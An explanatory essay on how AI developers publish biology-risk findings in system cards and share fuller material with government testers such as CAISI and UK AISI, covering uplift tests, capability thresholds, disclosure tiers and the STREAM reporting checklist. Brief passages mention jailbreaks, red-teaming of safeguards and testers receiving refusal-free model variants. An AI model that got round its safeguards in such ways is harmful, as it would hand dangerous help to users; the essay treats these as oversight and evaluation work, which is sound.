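# Public System Cards and the Fuller Biology Risk Material Shared with Government Testers

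## What is a system card, and what else can government testers be given?

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the safeguards around it. Anthropic and OpenAI use the term; Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. The developer writes the card itself, chooses the tests and decides how much detail to include, within the limits of a few recent laws.

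Biology can be a small part of a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) covers offensive content, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), health advice, factual errors, deception and bias before catastrophic risk, which includes biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biology, the concern is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with the same person using other resources such as textbooks and a search engine. Much of the knowledge that helps a virology student would also help someone trying to make a weapon, so the developer has to estimate how much difference the model would make, not just list what it knows.

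Some outsiders see more than the system card. The most important are two government bodies that test models for the developers, often before release. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### Four kinds of biology test

The cheapest test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers and, usually, a score from human experts for comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. The median expert scored 22.1%, and every model in OpenAI's comparison did better. On another set of 108 questions about common published laboratory procedures, every model scored below the experts' 54%. Part of the contrast comes from the baselines, since 22.1% is an individual expert's score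 and 54% is the consensus score of a panel of 19 scientists with PhDs. A reader who saw only one of the two results would get a rather different picture of the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, ask for the kind of help an attacker would want and judge how useful the answers would be. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes two parts of this work in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its account of a joint British and American test in 2024. A scientist watches the model at work to judge its abilities, while machine learning experts try to break its safeguards, and testing one reveals little about the other. SecureBio's staff held open-ended conversations with early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that the model consistently recognised high-risk requests and kept its answers brief and general. They said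 they had not systematically checked whether a jailbreak would change that.

An agentic task gives the model tools and a goal. In one of OpenAI's, GPT-5.5 had a computer and a browser and had to identify which of five similar proteins bound to its target. It showed minimal ability to do this. OpenAI chose 50% correct as its threshold for concern, reasoning that biological projects take many steps and that errors compound.

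A controlled uplift trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers split volunteers of similar background into two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, at least for that task and those volunteers. Trials need many people and a lot of time, and companies do not run them for every release. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its system cards, that it ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, without human experts or participants, because that small model is not at the frontier. None of the seven in-house biology tests in the GPT-5.5 card is an uplift trial either.

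All of these methods can understate a model's ability, because the results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or repeated attempts. When the American institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model scored well below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice research questions, but it sometimes beat the experts once testers connected it to bioinformatics software. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.5 results as a lower bound for much the same reason.

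### The thresholds

Each company acts on test scores through a policy that names capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. The Anthropic rows below follow the company's October 2026 descriptions. The OpenAI rows paraphrase its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind row paraphrases its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the "CBRN" in the name of the one listed here stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

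| Company | Threshold | What the model could do | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | Release with matching safeguards, including filters that detect and block such requests |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help develop novel chemical or biological weapons, which otherwise takes rare expertise | Stronger safeguards than at CB-1 |
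| OpenAI | High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human | Adequate safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | An internal review must find the safeguards adequate before general release |

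CB-1 is close to High, and CB-2 roughly matches Critical. Google DeepMind's level is harder to match to the others because it depends more on the scale of harm and the attacker's resources than on whether the weapon is new.

OpenAI is "treating" GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and Anthropic "treats" Claude Sonnet 5.5 as meeting CB-1. With this wording, neither company claims to have proved that its model can do what the threshold describes, and each applies the safeguards with or without that proof. A company can also tighten safeguards when a model hasn't reached a higher threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, yet gave it broader restrictions than Claude Opus 5, which also limit access to some biology research abilities with both good and harmful uses.

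In each case, the company itself decides whether its model has reached the threshold, which is a large part of why it matters who else can check.

### CAISI and UK AISI

The US institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and refocused it on competitiveness and foreign threats (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). Its name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation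 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The GPT-5.5 card predates that change and uses the name CAISI.

The centre's job is similar under either name. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. NIST lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks.

The British institute also dates from November 2023, and it too was called an AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both bodies' staff carried out the 2024 joint test. Governments also have knowledge that a company would struggle to hire. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and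 how. For GPT-5.5, CAISI brought in other parts of the US government to help judge whether the model could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security.

Neither body has a general power to block a release. The closest American arrangement is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners receive it. The same section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, so a model with alarming biology abilities could fail to qualify if it were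 mediocre at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the order contains no public definition of "covered frontier model".

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, for reviews covering chemical and biological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both bills were in committee when those articles appeared in November.

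CAISI's position is weak. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had become the centre's informal supervisor. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre has not gone completely silent, since NIST has announced its guidance on preparing for incidents, but members of Congress were already asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped.

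UK AISI has more money but less control over what it can test, because the leading developers are American. In September 2026 it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The security plans he announced at the time included no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers, as Nuala Polo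 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained to ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### Three meanings of "fuller"

Government testers can get more than the public in three ways. They can read a fuller document, such as an internal paper the developer never meant to publish, or a system card or risk report without its redactions (the passages removed before publication). A risk report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk across all its models. Testers can also use the model themselves. Finally, they can receive raw data, such as individual test results, and have the developer's staff answer their questions.

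Developers can give testers different levels of access to a model because its safeguards sit in more than one place. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, scan the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI switched off the biology filters for SecureBio, but the GPT-5.5 versions it supplied still refused so often on one agentic test that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from that test. CAISI received a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another with reduced refusals. In its 2025 account, Anthropic describes giving both governments models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with "helpful-only" variants, which comply with requests that an ordinary model would refuse. Testers need the unprotected versions to measure what a model can do and the protected versions to find out what a customer could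 extract.

An invented case shows how the three kinds of access differ. A developer runs an uplift trial on a new model called Heron. Forty volunteers complete the same written assignment, twenty with Heron and twenty with only the internet, and graders mark their answers out of 100. In the public card, the developer reports "modest uplift" and gives no figures.

A government office that receives the unredacted report learns that the average score was 30 without Heron and 39 with it, and can read why the developer considers nine points modest, but it cannot try Heron. A second office gets Heron itself for two weeks, with its refusals removed, but no documents. Its scientists ask their own questions and are impressed by the answers, but they know nothing about the trial. A third office gets only the spreadsheet of forty scores. It can see that seventeen of the people who used Heron averaged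 30, the same as the group without it, and that the other three averaged 90. The published phrase was defensible, but readers could not tell from it that three people had done extremely well. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether those three were better biologists to begin with or better at using Heron, so the office would have to ask the developer.

The public evidence for these kinds of access is uneven. Model access is the easiest to confirm, since OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST have all described particular tests of particular models, although UK AISI withheld its biology findings from the 2024 exercise. For documents and data, Anthropic's 2025 account is unusually specific. The company gave government testers details of how its safeguards were built, reports on them, known weaknesses and the live scores its classifiers assigned, and was in touch with the testers daily at critical phases.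 Nearly all of this material concerns how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic does not mention handing over an unredacted risk report or the raw results of its biology tests. OpenAI names the two versions of GPT-5.5 that CAISI tested for biology but mentions no accompanying documents or data. CAISI may still have had such material, but a record of model access is not evidence that it did. Anyone who claims that a government "saw more" therefore has to specify whether it saw a document, a model or the data.

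## Why are biology findings published in one version and shared in another?

The argument for two versions has three premises: some details of a biology test would help an attacker, the people who check the developer's conclusion need some of those details, and the developer can give them to a few trusted readers without everyone else getting them. If all three are true, the developer should publish the harmless part and share the rest privately.

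Each premise is true of some details and false of others, so the argument can justify withholding particular details but not a general habit of saying little.

### Do the details help attackers?

Some biology findings would clearly be dangerous to publish in full. An information hazard is a risk that true information will spread to people who could misuse it, and a detailed plan for a biological attack is an obvious example. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, lists several kinds of information that may need to be shared only with a limited group, including detailed threat scenarios, information about specific pathogens and any new route to harm that assessors find. An average score on a set of questions is much less useful to an attacker. But NIST also warns that several pieces of information can cause harm in combination, so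 a developer can't establish that a document is safe to publish by checking each sentence separately.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a second kind of risk in its March 2025 issue brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum worries about attention hazards, meaning that a report with no dangerous instructions could still make people aware that AI might help with a biological attack. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because any system card that discusses biological weapons draws some attention to them. A developer who applied this reasoning strictly would publish no biology results.

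The law can restrict publication too. Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They often test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. These tasks are safer to describe in public, but readers need to know how closely they resemble the dangerous ones, and explaining that fully is itself hazardous.

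### Do trusted readers need them, and can they keep them secret?

An outside evaluator who doesn't know how the developer set up a model can't tell whether it failed to answer dangerous questions because it lacks the knowledge or because of the developer's standing instructions to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that internal methods and results help evaluators interpret their own findings and verify a company's claims. Government testers know about real attackers, so they could also spot a mistaken threat scenario.

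Trusted readers don't need everything, though. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that the structure of a risk model (an estimate of how harm could come about) is often more useful to share than its raw numbers. Similarly, a reader can learn a lot about a test from how its questions were chosen and checked, without seeing the most dangerous ones. Trusted readers most need to know how the developer ran the test and why its results are relevant to a real attack.

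The premise about leaks has the least support. *Expanding External Access* concedes that sharing internal results increases information security risks, and the Forum cites no record of how well trusted readers have kept such material secret. The Forum's scheme doesn't depend on them always doing so, since it withholds some information even from them. A more modest version of the premise is common sense. Fewer readers mean fewer chances of a leak, so more dangerous details should go to fewer people.

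### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers by audience. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Tier 3 is for parties responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as the developer and, when appropriate, a government agency. As a government agency, UK AISI could therefore qualify to see one item under Tier 2 and another under Tier 3.

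| Tier | Information | What the Forum recommends | Can the result change the tier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Research question | State it without exposing a hazardous threat scenario | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field and perhaps the sub-field | No |
| 1 | High-level methods | Give the type of test and, for a benchmark, one sample question without hazardous details | No |
| 1 | Public benchmarks | Report methods and results in full | No |
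| 1 | Participants | Describe their biology expertise and experience with the model | No |
| 1 | Models tested | Name them, with exceptions for especially vulnerable models | Yes |
| 1 | Task examples | Publish harmless ones | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis method | Explain how the testers calculated the results | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Give accuracy, human performance and the general risk level | Yes |
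| 1 | Limitations | Admit bias, weak statistics and doubts about generalising | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Share with trusted contacts, but keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Share detailed designs and sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| 2 | Detailed analysis | Explain what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
| 2 | Model enhancements | Describe the tools or extra training that raised performance | Yes |
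| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | Tell only those who need to act | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Withhold the data that improved biology scores | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Share only with developers, evaluators or security bodies that need them | No |

Details can move from the public version to the restricted one, or the other way. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but should withhold the name if the results expose a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If the model is already public, the Forum leans towards naming it so that outside security experts can help. The developer can share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Some of the "no" rows are also flexible, since footnotes allow a developer to be vague about the sub-field or the participants when the results are sensitive.

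The Forum would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keep them fully private. This is a loss for public readers, who get full methods for the public question sets but only an outline of the most direct test of uplift.

### The dispute over elicitation

Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, which the Forum calls "model enhancements." A low score means little if the testers barely tried to draw out the model's abilities, and other researchers can't reproduce a result without knowing what tools the model had. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to record each change they make so that others can judge whether the test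 was fair.

An account of what made a model better at dangerous tasks may help an attacker make the same improvements. The Forum found too little agreement for Tier 1 and chose Tier 2. It suggests that developers might still publish the hours they spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. Readers could then spot a developer who hardly tried, but not one who spent hundreds of hours on the wrong approach.

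### Why a negative result may call for more openness

Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more, in every category, when they claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability (an "inability safety claim"). They reasoned that outsiders need the details to review the claim, and that the details should be less dangerous if the model lacks the ability. But when a model crosses a capability threshold, a developer may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall risk level.

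The point about review seems strong, because one good demonstration can show that a model has an ability, while a failed test shows only that the model didn't display it under those conditions. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims should survive severe attempts to refute them, and that no finite set of tests can give complete assurance about a general-purpose model.

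I find the point about hazard less convincing. It is partly circular, because the details are safe to publish only if the negative result is correct, which is what the reader wants to check. A threat scenario also stays dangerous when one model fails to help with it, since an attacker could use a different model or none.

The experts' rule is also hard to apply when a model falls between two thresholds. The same tests could show that the model can help with known weapons and support a claim that it can't help with novel ones. Precautionary classifications raise a similar problem because the developer makes no claim either way about what the model can do.

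Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for sharing information with authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk". The company decides what information to share. This provision doesn't cover a model that the company has judged to be below that level, even though an outside tester might catch a mistake in that judgement.

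### One evaluation with two possible results

A developer tests a hypothetical model called Plover on 150 private questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Human experts average 50%, and the developer has decided beforehand that a higher score would cross its threshold. Staff spend 200 hours on prompts and tools.

Plover scores 34%, and the developer announces that Plover lacks the ability. Under the ordinary tiers, the public learns the research question, the type of test, the experts' backgrounds, the two scores, the study's limitations and one harmless sample question. A developer who accepted the case for extra openness would also publish the 200 hours, the tools and the number of attempts per question. An outsider might then notice that Plover had only one attempt at each question, when an attacker could make a hundred, and might ask for another test. The developer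 would still share the full threat scenario only with trusted readers.

If Plover scored 81%, the developer might publish only that the model had crossed the threshold and would have stronger safeguards. Government testers could receive the detailed scores, the threat scenario and the elicitation methods. If testers had also found a specific way past the safeguards, then until the developer fixed the problem, Tier 3 would limit that finding to people who could act on it. It is unclear whether the public should see the 81% figure, because accuracy is normally a Tier 1 finding, but the brief also allows a developer to publish only the overall risk level.

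After the high score, outsiders have less reason to doubt the developer's account of what Plover can do. The claim now in doubt is that the safeguards stop customers from getting dangerous help. This is also a claim that something can't be done, so outsiders have the same reason to want the evidence, but publishing it could weaken the safeguards.

### Hazard, trade secrets and spoiled tests

A developer may also withhold a test because it cost money to build and a rival would want it. The Forum's brief often mentions this reason alongside hazard. The in-depth methods it describes may include datasets that are "too sensitive" or proprietary, and it gives misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as reasons to keep training data private. Navaie likewise proposes one four-level disclosure ladder for both information hazards and commercial confidentiality.

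Keeping test questions private also has a scientific purpose, which is to reduce what evaluators call contamination. If the questions become public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

These are reasons to withhold material from different people. Hazard is a reason to keep it from potential attackers, but not from vetted officials. Commercial secrecy is a reason to keep it from rivals, including some in the Forum's trusted networks. Contamination is a reason to keep test questions from anyone who trains models, including the developer being tested.

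Public readers usually can't tell why something was withheld. SecureBio's unpublished virology questions, for example, could be dangerous, commercially valuable, vulnerable to contamination, or all three, and OpenAI's published score would look the same. Developers could state the reason for each omission. That wouldn't prove the reason was genuine, but it would give trusted readers a specific claim to check.

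### Does secrecy protect companies from criticism?

Withholding biology findings from the public version also protects the developer, at least to some extent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside assessors could report on a developer, notes that keeping findings confidential limits reputational and legal risks as well as security risks. A developer that decides which of its own findings to publish could call an embarrassing one hazardous, and the public would have no way to check.

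Defenders of confidentiality can reply that publication would make companies less candid. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop warned that, without liability protections, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risks. A frank private report is more useful to a government tester than a bland public one, and a company that expected every finding to become public might investigate less.

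I think the reply justifies a private channel, but not letting the developer alone decide what goes into it. Someone outside the company has to see the full version and be free to say whether the public one is fair. Announcing only that a review took place is not enough, because readers wouldn't learn what the reviewers found or whether the developer dealt with it. *Embedded Assessments* also discusses standard ratings and publishing the developer's planned follow-up. Both could give the public useful information without exposing hazardous details.

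### Canadian and American guidance

The Forum widens access only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe, whereas Canada's AI safety institute favours transparency by default. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its guidance on the website of the Canadian innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to maximise transparency and then withhold specific things. These exceptions, which do not include commercial secrets, are dangerous datasets, insights from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions at risk of contamination.

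The Canadian guidance also has three audiences, but they are the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the developers who need detailed findings to fix their systems. When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, evaluators should explain how they created and validated it, perhaps with synthetic examples. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer and give a margin of uncertainty for almost every score. In ISED's example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a plausible range of 74% to 89%. None of these disclosures would help an attacker. ISED also wants disclosure expectations to be proportionate to a system's impact and risk, which suggests asking more of the developer of a dangerous model, whereas the Forum's brief could allow that developer to say less.

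NIST's 2025 draft is closer to the Canadian position. It recommends publishing as much detail about data and methods as public safety allows. For uplift studies, it suggests disclosing how the researchers chose the sample size and participants, how much time they allowed and how they stopped the groups from sharing information. It also suggests disclosing the tools a model had and the number of test runs, which is closer to the view of the experts who wanted elicitation methods in Tier 1. The draft allows for a restricted audience, and notes that export controls and rules on dangerous pathogen research may limit what developers can share.

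NIST has since issued two broader drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, January 2026) announced one on running and reporting benchmark tests. The other, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers what developers should tell the public about models and datasets, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September. Developers don't have to follow any of these documents.

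## What do the public cards leave out about biology tests?

Guidance from Canada and NIST describes what developers should publish about biology tests. In 2025, two groups of researchers examined what companies had published, and both found gaps that the fear of helping an attacker can't explain. For example, companies sometimes left out the margin of error on a score or the test's maximum score.

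### The STREAM checklist

One group worked from STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its authors came from organisations such as SecureBio, Stanford, the research centre GovAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Medical researchers have a similar checklist, CONSORT, for reporting clinical trials.

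STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test concerns, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or software marked the answers |
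| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the developer obtained them, or a reason for having none and some other comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

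Some of these criteria are alternatives, so a single test normally has to meet at most 23 of them. For example, if software marks the answers, the developer doesn't have to describe human markers.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details. A developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for also giving all or most of the further details. A developer that misses the minimum scores zero, even if it gives other details. For uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error, such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of times the developer ran the test.

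McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests only if it fully satisfies every criterion. This standard is of little use for judging a single report, because a developer that omits how it recruited its markers fails just like one that publishes no scores. The individual criteria are more useful because they show what information is missing.

A developer could also earn full marks on STREAM by describing a bad test completely, because STREAM measures only whether the card itself gives readers the information they need to judge the test. If human scores on a benchmark appear only in the academic paper that introduced it, the card gets no credit for them.

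The standard gives developers two ways to withhold details that are unsafe to publish. A developer can black out part of a sample question, such as the name of the pathogen, and leave enough for readers to see what kind of task it is. In the sample that McCaslin and colleagues made up, the developer also gives the approximate length of the longer missing passages and ranks the question for difficulty. When redaction isn't enough, the developer can avoid losing marks for the omission by giving the full details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the card.

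The second option connects the public version to the private one because STREAM requires the tester to make a public statement about the specific material the developer withheld. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a government tester could receive a developer's elicitation methods without the public ever learning what the tester thought of them. Reporting that CAISI had tested the model wouldn't be enough for STREAM, because CAISI can run its own tests without checking the developer's.

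### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. But all three came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have written them to fit it.

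For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored every criterion separately. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. One researcher did the first scoring of the Gemini report alone because time was short. The researchers sent their judgments to each company's safety team for comment before finishing.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. These totals include any criterion that any company met on any test, and individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its questions on laboratory procedures, but 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

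The companies often left out different things. For SecureBio's virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers of the Gemini report could see that the new model beat earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with a scientist. Reed and colleagues took the missing human scores from published papers and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six benchmarks and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that one of these comparisons is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

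All three companies missed the remaining seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

The danger of publishing sample questions is a weak reason to leave them out, because a company can redact them, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing one question is also much less likely to contaminate training data than publishing a whole test. The Claude 4 report gave no sample from its private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to reason and plan.

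Elicitation methods are harder to disclose because the details could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues recommend that a company publish what it can and give the rest to an independent party, which would publicly vouch for the work. They would have given credit for such a statement, but no company earned any on this criterion. Companies may have described their elicitation methods to government testers, but no tester vouched for those methods in the reports well enough to make up for the missing details.

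The companies have the least excuse for omitting what evidence would have changed their conclusions, because they could state it without revealing any biology. A company could meet this criterion by writing that it would have raised the model's risk level if the model had beaten experts on two more tests. OpenAI already set indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how the results would combine. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together, and they don't ask it to bind itself in advance. But if a company can't name any result that would have changed its decision, readers can't tell whether the tests affected that decision.

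These scores are the judgments of three people who all helped write STREAM, and other readers might mark some items differently. The comparison also leaves out expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which STREAM doesn't cover.

### Red-teaming and uplift trials

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They used "benchmarks" to mean closed questions with automatic marking, a narrower definition than STREAM's.

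The percentages are based on small numbers of tests. Ho and Berg counted 4 benchmarks among 10 tests for Claude Opus 4, 2 among 4 for OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and 4 among 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they had classified one more of OpenAI's tests as a benchmark, the share for o3 and o4-mini would have risen from 50% to 75%.

When benchmarks make up a large share of a card's tests, the card is easier to interpret but gives less direct evidence of uplift. Ho and Berg thought readers could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because sample questions are usually available in the card or a published paper. The companies described most of their other tests so briefly that Ho and Berg couldn't tell what those tests measured.

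Their best example is Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which concerned the acquisition of biological weapons. The baseline score for people using only the internet was 25%. Anthropic stated that a fivefold uplift would indicate significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the marks stop at 100%. Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without making clear how the two figures were related. Ho and Berg guessed that raw uplift meant the gain divided by the score with the model:

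(125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8

The guess fits, but it doesn't solve the puzzle. Any fivefold increase gives 0.8 under this formula, whatever the maximum mark is.

Anthropic could have cleared this up by publishing the maximum mark, which would not have helped an attacker. It had a better reason to withhold the marking scheme, which might reveal what a good plan contains. Ho and Berg could spot the problem only because Anthropic had disclosed more than its rivals, since they could not have checked a bare report of "modest uplift". Anthropic reported the most tests and was the only company to set clear risk thresholds for individual ones.

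Unpublished tests also make it hard to compare companies. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence couldn't rule out that the model would help an amateur. The limited reporting would have been a bigger problem if Anthropic had claimed that the model was below the threshold.

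### What does a virology score of 59% mean?

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. An older model, o1, also scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

The answer format probably hid o3's improvement over o1. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which a model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones, though it published that advice only after the o3 report. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

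The format also affects the comparison with people. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, but they took the harder version. The 59% that o3 scored on the easier version is 2.7 times the experts' average, while its 44% on the harder version is about twice their average. The format may not explain the whole difference between o3's two scores, because OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

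The reader also needs the margin of error. If the test had 350 questions, as OpenAI's virology test for GPT-5.5 did, the limited number of questions alone would put the plausible range for the 59% score at roughly 54% to 64%. A model's answers can also vary between runs, so the reader needs to know how many times OpenAI ran the test.

Elicitation details, such as the number of attempts and the tools available, would help readers judge whether 59% was close to the model's limit.

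A sample question would help readers judge how the tests relate to weapons. Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative than the other common benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge that people rarely write down. But it can't measure someone's manual skill or show whether they have access to a laboratory.

Finally, the reader needs to know what score would have changed OpenAI's decision about o3. If 75% would have led to the same classification, the 59% score had little influence on it.

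Most of this information is safe to publish.

| What the reader needs | Is it hazardous? |
| --- | --- |
| One sample question and answer | Partly. The developer can remove the pathogen and key technical details, and keep the other questions private |
| Number of questions and answer format | No |
| Human scores, qualifications and test conditions | No |
| Margin of error and number of runs | No |
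| Model version and safeguards in force | Usually not, unless the results expose a serious weakness in that version |
| Elicitation | Partly. Hours, attempts and computing limits are safe, but effective prompts or extra training may not be, and ways past the safeguards should go only to trusted testers |
| The score that would have changed the decision | No, although the threat scenario behind it may be |

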